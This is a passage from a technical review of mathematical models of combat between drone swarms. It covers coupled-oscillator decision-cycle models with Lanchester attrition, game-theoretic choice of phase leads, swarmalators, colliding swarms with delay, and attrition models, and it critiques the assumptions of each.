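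The equation for the lead suggests how such a reversal can happen. In the 1.8° example, Blue's lead over the naturally faster Red depends on the pulls between the two sides. If those pulls weaken in proportion to the strength both sides have left, Blue's lead is gone by the time the sides are down to 76% of their original strength. Red then takes the lead, overtakes Blue in numbers when each side has lost about half its force, and goes on to win. If the pulls did not weaken, Blue would win with 519 left. A lead that comes from influencing the opponent's cycle is therefore more fragile than one that comes from being naturally faster, at least if that influence depends on how many units remain.

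In the model by McLennan-Smith and colleagues, a side's coupling weakens as the opponent's strength grows, which represents the stress of facing a large enemy. Destroying enemy units therefore helps a side to coordinate, whereas in the example above the fighting steadily weakens the pulls that keep Blue ahead. Both ideas are plausible, and they affect the course of a long battle differently.

### What the sine rule does to a large lead

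The sine makes a lead pay only up to a point. The table follows Blue as it moves further and further ahead.

| Blue's actual lead | Blue's multiplier | Red's multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quarter of a cycle | 1 | 0 |
| Half a cycle | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Three quarters of a cycle | 0 | 1 |
| Full cycle | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The benefit of being ahead peaks at a lead of a quarter of a cycle and disappears at half a cycle. Between half a cycle and a full cycle, the lead makes Blue weaker than Red, because the model treats being three quarters of a cycle ahead as being a quarter behind. It treats a full cycle ahead as level. The model therefore can't represent Blue having completed one whole decision cycle more than Red, which many people would take to be the meaning of getting inside an opponent's loop.

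Under the sine rule, deciding more often also brings almost no advantage. In the earlier timeline, with two-second cycles against three-second ones, the rule puts Blue ahead for three seconds and behind for the next three. Over a long battle, both sides' multipliers average one half, even though one side makes 50% more decisions than the other.

The argument for a periodic rule comes from the parent model, in which Kalloniatis and Zuparic gave no credit for lapping an opponent because the two sides would then be working through increasingly disconnected cycles. This reasoning has some merit, since if Blue acts three times before Red acts once, Blue's second and third actions can't respond to anything new Red has done. But it supports a benefit that levels off. It doesn't explain why the benefit should fall back to zero, or why a side three quarters of a cycle ahead should be unable to do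 any damage.

The periodic rule makes most sense when each cycle is a separate race. Suppose the two sides compete for a new set of positions every ten seconds, and earlier rounds don't affect the current one. Then only the order of arrival in the current round matters, and an extra cycle completed earlier gives no advantage. The rule makes much less sense for attrition, where the effects of earlier rounds accumulate.

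A modeller could instead use a rule that rises with the total lead and then stays at its maximum. Such a rule has to count completed cycles, which an angle alone doesn't record. When both sides aim for 90°, Red would then keep its advantage permanently instead of losing it to Blue every 65 time units.

McLennan-Smith and colleagues also use the sine of the lead, but give it less effect. Their multiplier is (sin D + 2)/2, which runs from 0.5 to 1.5, so a side that is a quarter of a cycle behind can still fight. A 30° lead is worth 1.67 to 1 in lethality, compared with 3 to 1 under the harsher rule, and the largest possible advantage is 3 to 1. In Lanchester's equations, a 30° lead now offsets an opponent 1.29 times as numerous instead of 1.73 times, and the 1.8° lead leaves about 370 survivors instead of 519.

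Under both rules, the first degree of lead adds more to a side's multiplier than any later one, because a sine is steepest at zero. This feature deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. With the harsher rule, the first degree adds about 3.5% to relative lethality, whereas the delay experiments suggested a threshold below which delays do no measurable harm. Delay and phase lead are different quantities, so this doesn't refute the sine rule. But if leads also have a threshold, 1.8° could easily fall below it, and the battle between equal forces would then be a draw.

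### An advantage by assumption

Ahern and colleagues begin by claiming that effective command and control can let a smaller or weaker force beat one with more resources and firepower. Their model can't be evidence for this, because it assumes that a side with a lead of less than half a cycle is more lethal, through the multiplier (1 + sin D)/2. When that side wins a simulated battle between equals, it wins because of this assumption. With a constant multiplier, the same phases would have produced a draw.

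The model is still useful for conditional questions. An analyst who assumes that a 30° lead triples relative lethality can calculate how many extra vehicles the lead is worth, or how far losses can go before the lead breaks down. The reversal at time 700 is one such result, and it isn't obvious from the assumptions. The size of the lethality benefit has to come from outside the model.

McLennan-Smith and colleagues tested which settings in their model most affect whether Blue wins. They ran the model with many combinations of settings. For each combination, they recorded the share of starting strengths from which Blue wins, and they then ranked the settings using two statistical methods. Blue's ability to find and reduce Red and the rate at which Red recruits mattered most. The difference in decision speed ranked in the middle, and the strength of coupling within each side ranked lower.

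The modellers then squared synchronisation to sharpen its effects, and internal coupling moved up the ranking, even though neither side's organisation or weapons had changed. The ranking therefore depends partly on how strongly the modellers let decisions affect combat, and it can't be used to decide whether a swarm's designer should spend money on faster decisions or better sensors.

McLennan-Smith and colleagues call the choice of feedback between decisions and combat one of the main challenges in building such a model. They expect other modellers to choose differently and say that any model of this type is hard to validate. In an earlier paper on the three-sided version, Zuparic and colleagues hoped that researchers might eventually measure the parameters in real systems.

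For swarms, part of that measurement is fairly straightforward in principle. An experimenter could give both sides the same number and type of vehicles, set the phase lead to several values in turn, and count the simulated hits each side scores per vehicle per minute. Plotting the ratio of the two rates against the lead would show whether the ratio follows a sine, rises only after a threshold, or doesn't change. The tests would have to include leads of more than half a cycle, where the sine rule's prediction is strangest. Hits would also have to be scored from the vehicles' actual positions and aim, because a simulator that already awards more hits to the side with the lead would assume the effect being tested.

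## What happens when both sides choose how far ahead to aim

Blue's best target of about 148° in the earlier example depends on Red keeping its own target at zero, which a real opponent probably would not do. When each side's best choice depends on the other's, finding it takes game theory, and the result can be very different from what a side would choose if only it could adjust its target.

### What it is worth to see the other side's move

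In the game of matching pennies, Blue and Red each lay down a coin. Blue wins a point from Red if the coins show the same face, and Red wins a point from Blue if they don't. This is a zero-sum game, because one side's gain equals the other's loss.

If both sides lay down their coins at the same moment, neither can do better than to toss them, because the opponent can exploit any habit. If Red shows heads 60% of the time, for example, Blue can win an average of 0.2 points a round by always showing heads. When both sides toss, each has an expected payoff of 0. Neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, which makes this pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. Tossing a coin is a mixed strategy, which leaves the move to chance, while always showing heads is a pure strategy.

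Now suppose Blue sees Red's coin before laying down its own. Blue wins every round, for a payoff of 1. If Blue reads the coin correctly only with probability q, where q is at least one half, it loses with probability 1 − q, and its expected payoff is 2q − 1. This is 0.5 when Blue is right three times out of four. All of the gain comes from information about Red's move, so speed helps Blue only if it lets Blue look at the coin and still respond in time.

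In a zero-sum game, being able to look can't leave Blue worse off, because Blue can always use the strategy it would have used without looking. In other games, looking can be a disadvantage. Suppose two survey teams can each map one of two fields, worth 3 points and 1 point, and both get nothing if they fly to the same one. If Blue visibly commits to the larger field, Red does best to take the smaller one, so Red gets 1 point to Blue's 3 despite having seen Blue's move and answered it correctly. If the teams instead choose at the same moment, with no way to settle who gives way, each goes to the larger field three quarters of the time in equilibrium. They choose the same field in ten cases out of sixteen and average 0.75 points each.

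Blue's commitment works only if Red sees it in time and believes that Blue won't turn back. A swarm known to replan ten times a second could find it hard to convince an opponent of this, so being able to change course quickly can be a handicap in such a contest. A fight in which each side cares only about the difference in losses is zero-sum, like matching pennies. Two swarms that would both rather avoid a collision are in a situation closer to that of the survey teams.

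### Making the target lead a choice

Kalloniatis and Zuparic called the target lead a "strategy" in their analysis of the two-sided oscillator model. Demazy and colleagues later built a game around the choice of target lead, in a chapter of the conference volume *Decision and Game Theory for Security* (2018). Blue and Red each choose a target lead between 0° and 180°. They choose only once, and at the same time. A computer then runs the model for a fixed period, using the hierarchy and random network from the earlier example, and scores each side.

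Each side's score is minus the square of the difference, in radians, between the lead it aimed for and the lead it got, so a side that gets exactly the lead it aimed for scores 0, the maximum. If either side's synchronisation is 0.9 or lower, both score −100, because the lead then means little.

Demazy and colleagues first let each side choose how far ahead to aim in steps of 5°, then repeated the search around the solution in steps of 2.25°. They found one equilibrium, in which Blue aims for 0° and Red, whose agents are naturally faster, aims for 9° and achieves it.

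According to the single equation for the lead, Blue could get 5.7° ahead of Red by raising its target to 30°. But it would then miss that target by 24°, and its score would fall from about −0.03 to −0.18. The scoring rewards a side for setting a target close to the lead it gets, so it favours modest targets even when a higher one would put the side in front. Blue would score even better by aiming to be 18° behind, but the game doesn't allow targets below zero. The equilibrium therefore depends on that limit as well as on the two sides' speeds.

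Demazy and colleagues also call the equilibrium dominant. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) defines a dominant strategy as one that is best whatever the other player does. According to the equation, Blue's equilibrium strategy is dominant for targets in this range, but Red's is not, because Red would do best with a target of 0° if Blue aimed for 9°.

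They then changed one setting at a time. Loosening the coupling within Blue, or giving Red a hierarchy instead of a random network, left both sides' choices unchanged. Swapping the two sides' natural frequencies reversed the result and gave Blue a lead of about 15°, more than the 9° that the single equation predicts. When they doubled the speed difference, Red's target rose to 15° in the published table. (Blue's score in the same table implies a lead of 19°, which is close to the equation's 18°, so the 15° may be a misprint.)

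Demazy and colleagues suggest from this that investing in individual agents may sometimes help more than improving the organisation. The evidence for that is weak because the score uses only the average lead after the sides have settled, and the links within a side barely affect that average as long as the side stays together. They acknowledge that the organisation might have more influence in a game with repeated choices.

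### The same choice, scored by damage

Scoring the sides by the combined model's damage rule gives a very different answer. Under that rule, Blue's advantage depends on the sine of its lead. The table shows the average of that sine for each side's four possible targets, calculated from the single equation with the same settings. Higher values are better for Blue and worse for Red.

| Blue's target | Red aims for 0° | Red aims for 60° | Red aims for 120° | Red aims for 180° |
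|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | −0.08 | −0.58 | −0.93 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.42 | −0.16 | 0 | 0.93 |
| 120° | 0.78 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 180° | 0 | −0.78 | −0.42 | 0.08 |

Eliminating dominated strategies solves this game. A strategy is dominated if another one does better whatever the opponent does. For Red, 60° is better than 180° in every row, so Red will never choose 180°. In the three remaining columns, 120° is always Blue's best choice, and Red's best response to 120° is 60°. With those targets, neither side holds a lead. Red laps Blue every 131 time units, so the advantage both sides were trying to gain averages zero.

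Even this result depends on the short list of targets, because with finer choices each side would have a reason to move away from the solution in the table. If Red aims for 60°, Blue could average 0.50 by aiming for 128° instead of 120°, because it would then spend most of each lap ahead. If Blue aims for 120°, Red could gain just as much by aiming for 52°. The single equation is also least reliable for these targets, since Demazy and colleagues found that Red's agents fall out of sync when the two targets add up to about 180°.

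### Choosing again during the fight

In 2022, Cullen and colleagues let each side change its target during a battle and scored each side by its final strength minus its opponent's. Each side chose one of four targets at times 0, 300, 600 and 900. A Blue decision cycle takes about 12.5 time units at its natural speed, so each choice lasted about 24 Blue cycles.

Early choices mattered most, as the square law would suggest. Across a range of test games, a simple method that looked only one decision ahead came within about 2% of the exact result on average. It was less accurate when both sides started with equal strength, with an average error of 13% of the range of outcomes. Small changes in coupling could also change the result substantially in these even contests. Planning several decisions ahead is therefore most useful when neither side starts with a clear advantage.

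The best way to organise a side also depended on its opponent. Blue, a hierarchy of 100 units, did best with an internal coupling of about 0.7 when Red had 47 units, and about 0.4 when Red also had 100. Cullen and colleagues attribute the harm from tighter coupling to rigidity.

Their 2023 preprint uses larger networks and adds the question of where each side should place its strength. Each side has 100 agents. A few of them, the hubs, have many links, while most, at the edge, have only one or two. Both sides use the same network and all agents have the same natural frequency, so neither side is faster than the other. Only three agents on each side face the enemy. The rest can pass strength to them along the network, more easily when their phases agree.

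Each side again chooses one of four targets at each of four decision points, which gives 16 pairs of choices each time and 16⁴, or 65,536, possible endings. The computer finds the equilibrium by working backwards from the endings, and must solve the equations for each ending it examines.

Cullen and colleagues reduce the work by pruning. Suppose the computer has checked all four Red replies to Blue's first option and found that the worst leaves Blue 5 units ahead. It then starts on Blue's second option and finds a reply that leaves Blue only 3 ahead. The second option's worst case must therefore be worse than the first's, so the computer skips Red's remaining replies to it and every later decision that would follow. At best, the computer examines only 7 pairs at each decision point instead of 16, or 2,401 endings in all. In the 2022 tests, pruning reduced the work to about a third and always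 gave the same answer as a full search. Cullen, Alpcan and Kalloniatis (2025) have since published a version that divides the calculation among processors, which should make larger games practical.

### Holding strength back or committing it

Cullen and colleagues varied how each side's starting strength was split between the hubs and the edge, and solved the game for each combination. The best placement depended on which agents do the fighting and how many routes the network has between agents. Each new agent joins the sparse version of the network with one link, which leaves only one route between any two agents, and joins the denser version with two links.

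| Agents that fight | Sparse network | Denser network |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs on both sides | Hold strength back at the edge | Hold strength back at the edge, with a small exception |
| Blue's hubs against Red's edge agents | Both commit strength to the fighters | Blue commits strength to its hubs |
| Edge agents on both sides | Hold strength back at the hubs | Commit strength to the fighters |

The exception occurs when the three fighters on each side can all engage one another and both sides have put nearly everything into their hubs. The side that committed more then wins narrowly.

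Holding strength back is surprising given Lanchester's square law, which favours using all of it at once. For fights between edge agents in the sparse network, Cullen and colleagues point to the bottleneck, since strength can reach the fighters by only a few paths. A rule in their equations may also contribute, because it makes an agent pass on less of its strength when it faces strong opponents and more when it faces weak ones. If Red puts everything into its fighters while Blue's are still weak, some of Red's strength flows back to the rear, and Blue's reserves flow forward. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because it also applies to edge agents in the denser network, where committing strength wins.

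Holding strength in reserve stops helping when the sides are structurally unequal. If Blue fights with its hubs and Red with edge agents, Blue can always concentrate more strength at the point of contact, so it should use that advantage at once. In the sparse network, Red also has to commit its strength, because holding it back makes a bad position worse.

These results are for one kind of network, and Cullen and colleagues drew their conclusions from a single example of it. Their maps also contain isolated points where the outcome differs sharply from the outcomes at nearby points, and such points appeared again when they generated other networks. The broad patterns are therefore more reliable than the outcome at any one setting.

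### When changing the target matters

Cullen and colleagues measure agility by how often the sides change their targets. The most one-sided results mostly came with frequent changes when both sides fought with edge agents, but not when Blue's hubs fought Red's edge agents. Cullen and colleagues conclude that agility matters when network links are sparse and neither side has a large structural advantage, but that it can't overcome a structural mismatch.

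The measurements don't fully support the first part of this conclusion. The maps count both sides' changes together, so they don't show whether the winner changed its target more often than the loser. Frequent changes might also be a sign of a fluid contest rather than the reason one side won. A better test would hold one side to a single target for the whole fight and measure how much strength it lost as a result.

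This kind of agility is also different from responding quickly, because both sides can change their targets only at the same four decision points. A side that noticed a change sooner would still have to wait for the next decision point, and a side with a faster cycle wouldn't get any extra ones.

### What each side knows

The players in these games know the equations, the networks and both sides' current condition exactly. The only thing a player doesn't know is the target its opponent is choosing at that moment. Cullen and colleagues (2022) argue that simultaneous choice suits fast decision-making, since neither side has an information advantage. But "getting inside the loop" usually means that one side sees the other's move and answers it, which simultaneous choice leaves out. The 2023 preprint calls its framework "Stackelberg", the usual name for a game in which one side moves first and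 the other responds, but its diagram shows both moving at once.

Both papers also assume that each side works out its best strategy and follows it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* warns that real players are not guaranteed to reach a Nash equilibrium. In a zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy limits a player's losses whatever the opponent does, but a player who departs from it loses that protection. Cullen and colleagues had Red aim for 180° at every decision point while Blue kept to its equilibrium strategy, and Red did worse. Blue might have won by more if it had adapted to Red's mistake.

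Cullen and colleagues consider only pure strategies, an assumption that directly affects their results. They justify it by saying that a battle is unlikely to be repeated many times. That isn't a strong reason, since choosing at random in matching pennies protects even a player who plays once. When a game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, they use security strategies, in which each side picks the option whose worst case is least bad.

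In matching pennies, Blue's worst case is −1 whichever face it shows, so its security payoff is −1, although it could expect 0 by tossing the coin. Blue would also get −1 if Red always saw its coin first. So wherever there is no pure equilibrium, the published payoff for Blue is the one it would get if Red could see each of Blue's choices before replying. The effect on the maps depends on how often a pure equilibrium is missing.

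An analyst could use the same arithmetic to measure decision advantage by solving the game twice, once with Red seeing Blue's choice before making its own and once with Blue seeing Red's. The difference between Blue's two payoffs is the value of seeing the other side's choice first. It is 2 in matching pennies and 0 in the table of four targets above, where Red would aim for 60° against Blue's 120° whether or not it saw that choice.

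### Games with late information

Late information can still be useful if the opponent keeps to its choice for long enough. Suppose Red tosses its coin every four seconds and leaves it in place between tosses. Blue sees each result one second late and can turn its own coin over at once. Blue breaks even on average during the first second and wins for the other three, so its average payoff is 0.75. If Blue's delay is d and Red holds each choice for a time h, the payoff is 1 − d/h. If Red tosses every second, Blue's information is always out of date and Blue has no advantage. Red can therefore protect itself by changing its choice more often, without learning anything about Blue.

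The coin can change completely at each toss, but a real situation usually carries over in part from one moment to the next, so even old information has some value. Mathematicians have studied games of this kind in general terms, without decision cycles or combat losses. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) includes a case in which one player is close to being one move behind. Two players influence a system that also changes at random. The second player learns the first player's observations immediately, but the first learns the second's after a delay of one step, so the second player's latest observation is the only information it has that the first lacks. Both players know all past actions, so the first player is behind only on the state of the system. The paper proves that this game meets the conditions for its method of finding equilibria.

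Longer delays make such games much harder to solve. *An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (2023) includes games in which each player learns the others' observations after d steps. To solve them, an analyst has to track every player's last d observations. With two players and ten possible observations each, there are 100 combinations for a delay of one step and a million for a delay of three.

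The two sides' delays can also differ, for example if one swarm has a slower radio network. Ye and Shi (2025), in *Linear-Quadratic Non-zero Sum Differential Game with Asymmetric Delayed Information*, give each player its own delay in a game that runs continuously. They derive a Nash equilibrium in which each player acts on an estimate of the current state, much as the delayed drones described earlier predict a target's position. Their result requires a system that responds in proportion to what the players do, and costs that grow with the square of the error. The Boyd–Kuramoto equations don't meet the first condition because they contain sines, although a linear approximation might be good enough near a settled lead.

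A side with better information may also benefit from waiting to use it. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) considers a player who sees everything and an opponent who sees only part of the situation, and proves that such a game has a definite value that an analyst can compute. In *State-Constrained Zero-Sum Differential Games with One-Sided Information* (2024), one player knows which of several targets it is heading for, and the other has to infer this from its movements. When the informed player started at equal distances from the possible targets, it tended to conceal its intention or deceive its opponent. Heading straight for the right target would have revealed it, so the player delayed that move. The uninformed player moved more cautiously than it would have if it had known the target.

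## Models of swarms that move, communicate and lose members

The Boyd–Kuramoto models do not represent where agents are. Each agent responds simultaneously to a fixed set of teammates and opponents throughout the fight. Ahern and colleagues use "manoeuvre" to mean the flow of strength along the links of a network. They contrast their model with a 2016 model by McLemore and colleagues, which places forces in space but leaves out command and control. A swarm model should include both, because a drone can respond only to what its sensors and radio can reach, and this changes as it flies.

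Suppose two swarms fly towards each other at 20 metres per second each, and every drone can detect others within 100 metres. A Blue drone and the Red drone directly opposite it are then in range of each other for five seconds. If their decision cycles take three seconds, each drone completes fewer than two in that time, so a phase lead that takes several cycles to build up would never appear. A network model, however, would keep the two drones linked for the whole battle. It would also represent a line of drones and a ring around the opponent in the same way if the links were the same.

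### Agents whose position and phase affect each other

A swarmalator, short for "swarming oscillator", is an agent that has both a position and a phase, each of which influences the other. Sar, O'Keeffe and colleagues (2025), in *Interplay of sync and swarm*, review the research that has grown from the first general model, which O'Keeffe and others published in 2017. For N agents with positions x and phases θ, the basic pair of equations is:

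dxᵢ/dt = (1/N) Σⱼ [ (xⱼ − xᵢ)/|xⱼ − xᵢ| × (1 + J cos(θⱼ − θᵢ)) − (xⱼ − xᵢ)/|xⱼ − xᵢ|² ]

dθᵢ/dt = (K/N) Σⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)/|xⱼ − xᵢ|

The first equation gives an agent's velocity. Every other agent both attracts and repels it, and the repulsion grows as two agents get closer, which prevents collisions. J sets how strongly phase affects the attraction. If J is positive, agents at similar points in their cycles attract each other more strongly. The second equation is Kuramoto's, except that the pull between two agents' phases weakens with the distance between the agents. K draws phases together if it is positive and drives them apart if it is negative.

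Two agents are enough to show the feedback. With J at 0.5, agents in the same phase settle 0.67 units apart, while agents half a cycle out of phase would settle 2 units apart. The coupling between phases is three times as strong at the shorter distance. Being in phase therefore brings agents closer, and being closer helps them stay in phase.

Larger groups settle into one of five patterns.

| Settings | Pattern | What the agents do |
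|---|---|---|
| K positive | Static sync | Form a disc, all in the same phase |
| K zero, J positive | Static phase wave | Form a ring, with phases in order around it |
| K slightly negative, J positive | Splintered phase wave | Break the ring into clusters of similar phase |
| K more negative, J positive | Active phase wave | Circulate around the ring as their phases change |
| K strongly negative, or both negative | Static async | Form a disc with all phases mixed together |

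The basic model still leaves out much of what a contest between swarms involves. It has only one group, and all the agents have the same natural frequency, so none decides faster than another. The agents also have no inertia, can reverse direction instantly, and respond to all the others at any distance without delay.

Sar and colleagues describe a version with random disturbances in which agents influence one another's phases only within a set distance. A positive K guarantees agreement in the basic model, but in this version the group may stay unsynchronised or keep circulating. Circulation appears mostly when the range is short. A swarm whose members all try to agree can therefore fail just because they are too spread out.

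In *Swarmalator networks with multihop coupling*, published in August 2026, Schref, Schilcher and Bettstetter consider it impractical for every agent to sense every other one, and cite earlier work which found that purely local coupling doesn't work either. In their model, agents interact directly only with their neighbours, but information about each agent's state spreads from neighbour to neighbour through the network. In a real swarm, each relay would take time. If it took a tenth of a second, an agent five relays away would appear as it was half a second earlier.

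Swarmalator models that include delay usually delay only the phases. This assumption comes from biology, where cells signal their internal state through chemicals, which takes longer than sensing a position. It also suits some drones, which can see a teammate's position with a camera but need a radio message, which an opponent does not send, to learn how far it is through its decision cycle.

### Red against Blue in space

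One variant that Sar and colleagues review comes closer to a contest by adding an outside source that pulses at its own rhythm. Agents near the source adopt its rhythm first. The synchronised group grows as the signal gets stronger, and above a threshold every agent follows the source, whatever its frequency. This resembles one side dictating the tempo, although the source never responds to the swarm.

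*Emergent behavior in an adversarial synchronization and swarming model* (McLennan-Smith, Roberts and Sidhu, 2020) includes an opponent that responds. Red and Blue swarmalators attract and repel one another in space while competing over phase, as in the Boyd–Kuramoto model. Three manoeuvres familiar from military theory emerge without being written into the agents' rules: flanking, where one swarm moves around the other's side; a pincer, where it closes in from two sides; and envelopment, where it surrounds the opponent.

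A simpler example with one agent on each side shows how a phase contest can produce a manoeuvre. It adapts the basic equations above and is not the 2020 model. Suppose each agent is most strongly attracted to its opponent when it holds its target phase lead, with J at 0.5. Both have a target of 60° ahead, and Blue has reached it. Blue's attraction to Red is then 1.5, and Red's attraction to Blue is 0.75. The two settle 0.89 units apart, with Blue advancing and Red retreating at the same speed, so Blue chases Red although neither has an instruction to chase or flee. With many agents, those on the same side also repel one another, which could well spread a pursuing group sideways around its opponent.

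McLennan-Smith and his co-authors classified the patterns using many measurements, including how densely the agents occupied different areas, how well clusters synchronised with one another, and how far apart the clusters were. One measurement would rarely be enough to tell patterns apart. For example, the average distance between the sides could be the same in a pincer and a full encirclement, even though the agents would form two dense areas in the pincer and an even ring in the encirclement.

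They then used these measurements to determine how the coupling settings affect which patterns to expect. Some transitions between patterns are sharp, so a slight change in coupling can replace one manoeuvre with another. Predicting a real swarm's behaviour from such a model would require accurate coupling values, which nobody has measured for two competing swarms.

The patterns also don't show that the manoeuvring side benefits. Attraction, repulsion and a contest of phases remove no agents, so surrounding the opponent doesn't weaken it. An encirclement could be a good position or just the shape that attraction and repulsion happen to produce. *King of the Hill* (2023) goes further and gives two swarms outcomes to compete for in a virtual environment. Its aim is to compare command structures and find out whether a better one can make up for a weaker force.

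### Late information in a collision

Carl Kolon of the US Naval Academy and Ira Schwartz of the Naval Research Laboratory added delay to a model of two swarms that meet in flight. In Kolon and Schwartz (2018), in *The Dynamics of Interacting Swarms*, each drone accelerates according to:

d²xᵢ/dt² = (α − β|vᵢ|²)vᵢ − (λ/N) Σⱼ ∇U(xᵢ(t), xⱼ(t − τ))

The first term brings the drone to its cruising speed, 0.45 with the settings used. The second attracts it to distant drones and repels it from close ones, with strength λ. To calculate this second term, the drone uses its own current position and the positions the other drones had τ time units ago.

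They directed two flocks of 25 drones at each other and varied the coupling strength and the angle at which the flocks met. In 400 collisions with the delay set to zero, they found three main outcomes. When coupling was weak, the flocks scattered unless they were flying almost parallel. With intermediate coupling they usually merged into one flock, and with strong coupling they formed a mill, in which the drones circle a fixed centre.

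The range of settings that produced a flock, the middle outcome, was smaller with a delay of 0.1 and had nearly vanished at 0.2. Delay made the drones more likely to scatter when coupling was weak and to mill when it was strong. Both delays are short, since a drone at cruising speed covers only 0.09 distance units in 0.2 time units, about 8% of the spacing at which two drones on their own would settle.

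A flock is vulnerable because its stability is neutral at best, meaning that nothing restores its original direction after a disturbance. With delay, each drone also sees all the others slightly behind their true positions, so forces that would otherwise balance no longer do. Kolon and Schwartz infer that animal flocks, which cope with delays, probably use some form of control that is missing from the equations.

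They told the outcomes apart by polarisation, which is the length of the sum of all the velocities divided by the sum of the speeds, but this measure can confuse one outcome with another. It is close to 1 for a flock and close to 0 for a mill, and they expected scattering to give a value in between. Two equal flocks that leave at right angles do give 0.71. But if the flocks pass straight through each other and continue in opposite directions, the value is 0, the same as for a mill. If they leave on nearly parallel courses, it is close to 1, as for a single flock. The boundaries between outcomes are therefore least reliable for collisions that are almost head-on or almost parallel.

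This model represents decision time explicitly as latency, τ, which is the same for all 50 drones. The results show what happens when every drone's information is late, but not what happens when one swarm has fresher information than its opponent. To measure that advantage, a modeller would have to give the two swarms different values of τ.

Kolon and Schwartz suggest that a defending swarm might stop another by drawing it into a mill. Their equations, though, have each drone respond to drones from the other swarm exactly as it does to those from its own. A swarm that ignored the defenders' drones, or only avoided hitting them, would be much harder to draw in.

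### When one swarm redirects another

Later work from the Naval Research Laboratory replaces maps of simulated outcomes with formulas. *Critical transition for colliding swarms* (2021) gives a minimum coupling below which two swarms can't form a mill, however far off-centre they collide. *Interacting Swarm Sensing and Stabilization* (2021) finds that, for two equal swarms, this minimum rises with the square of their speed and is inversely proportional to the number of members. Faster swarms need stronger coupling, much as a faster spacecraft needs a stronger gravitational pull to stay in orbit. The work also included a collision between eight real robots and eight virtual ones.

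*Redirecting counter-moving swarms through collision* (Hindes, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) models two swarms with different preferred velocities and determines whether they merge and travel together or separate again. In one simulation, 10 Red wheeled robots with a preferred velocity of 0.16 metres per second to the left meet 20 Blue ones with a preferred velocity of 0.05 metres per second to the right. The merged group moves at the average of all 30 preferred velocities, which is 0.02 metres per second to the left. Red reverses the direction of a swarm twice its size because its preferred speed is more than three times Blue's.

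Hindes and colleagues also find that the smallest number of Red agents able to reverse Blue in a head-on collision doesn't depend on how many Blue agents there are. Each Red agent pulls on every Blue agent at once, and to stop a Blue agent, their combined pull has to cancel its drive. The required number therefore depends on how strongly each Blue agent drives forward. A larger Blue swarm, however, pulls harder on Red, so Red needs a higher preferred speed to keep its direction.

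This result depends on the two swarms attracting each other. Hindes and colleagues also simulate Red robots that follow Blue robots while Blue tries to avoid them. Redirection then requires the attraction to outweigh the repulsion, after adjusting both for their range and for how strongly each swarm drives towards its preferred velocity. The outcome also depends on the difference between the swarms' velocities. In one set of runs, the swarms merged when Red's preferred sideways speed was 0.05 metres per second, formed a slightly unstable merged group at 0.06, and separated at 0.1.

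The condition for merging closely resembles the condition for a constant phase lead, with preferred velocities in place of natural decision speeds. But this model does not include decision time. Its agents respond continuously to current positions, and "speed" means only how fast they travel.

### Destroyed drones that still frighten attackers

Three 2026 models of moving swarms also include losses. The first, *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control*, models defenders protecting a valuable asset from an attacking swarm. The attackers head for the asset but steer away from nearby defenders, so the defenders can protect it by destroying attackers or herding them away. A computer searches for the defender flight paths that give the asset the best chance of survival.

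Losses make this search difficult because each random loss of a drone changes the forces on all the others, and there are far too many possible sequences of losses to optimise over. The researchers therefore tried three simplifications, in all of which each drone's probability of survival falls during the battle. In the first, the drone influences the others at full strength throughout. In the second, its influence falls along with its probability of survival. In the third, its influence disappears once that probability drops to 50%.

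The first version led to what the paper calls "ghost herding", in which defenders that are almost certainly destroyed still repel attackers, and the optimiser exploited this. In a battle of 200 defenders against 2,066 attackers, the first version greatly overestimated the asset's chance of survival, while the other two versions gave estimates close to the average of 200 simulations with random losses.

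Ghost herding also explains why the first version needed only 21 defenders against 50 attackers, while the two better versions needed 52 and 65. Those figures apply when the attackers' weapons have 10% more range. When the defenders had the 10% advantage instead, the two better versions needed 37 and 30 defenders, but the first version still needed 21. This strongly suggests that its defenders were winning through herding and that weapons hardly mattered.

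Neither side takes time to decide how to move. The defenders follow paths fixed before the battle, and the attackers respond instantly to whatever is near them. Decision time could be implicit in the firing rates, if the time between shots includes choosing a target.

Ghost herding unintentionally models an extreme case of latency, in which attackers never notice that a defender has been destroyed and so keep avoiding it. In the realistic versions, they notice immediately. Real attackers would take some time to notice a loss and would briefly avoid the ghost, so the number of defenders needed would probably lie between the numbers for these two cases.

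### What a higher firing rate is worth

*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, from March, examines how much of one quality makes up for a lack of another. In its battle scenario, Red flies towards an asset and Blue flies out to meet it. Each drone fires at the nearest enemy. Across the numbers, firing rates and weapon ranges tested, the effective size of the attacking swarm alone predicts the outcome well. Effective size is proportional to the number of attackers multiplied by roughly the 0.6 power of the ratio of Red's firing rate to Blue's. Blue wins when it has about twice as many drones as Red's effective size.

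Lanchester's square law would give a power of 0.5 and his linear law a power of 1, so these moving swarms behave more like the square law. The result is specific to this simulation, and the researchers do not claim that it holds for real drones.

Decision time doesn't appear explicitly here either, but the formula can be used to estimate its effect if it is treated as part of the firing rate. Suppose a Blue drone takes four seconds between shots and spends one of them choosing a target. Cutting the choosing time to half a second raises the firing rate by 14%, so Blue needs about 8% fewer drones, or 46 instead of 50. The benefit is small because choosing a target takes only a quarter of the time between shots. Even instant decisions would reduce the number of drones needed by only about 16%.

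Movement rules can matter more than any of these rates. In one battle, 40 Red drones fought 40 Blue drones with identical weapons and flight characteristics. Red won because its drones steered around Blue's, which flew straight at the centre of the Red swarm and ended up chasing it from behind.

A second scenario measures the value of communication. Underwater vehicles divide up an area to search, and some are lost on the way. If they don't share information, a lost vehicle's findings are lost with it, and no other vehicle searches the rest of its section. The scenario compares swarms by effective size, which combines the number of vehicles with their speed, sensor range and loss rate. To search 20% of the area, swarms that didn't communicate needed about three times the effective size of swarms that did. To search 80%, they needed about ten times the effective size of swarms that did. These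 figures probably overstate the benefit of communication, because news of a loss reaches the whole group instantly in the simulation. According to the paper, it would really spread gradually, by one section in each direction with each sweep.

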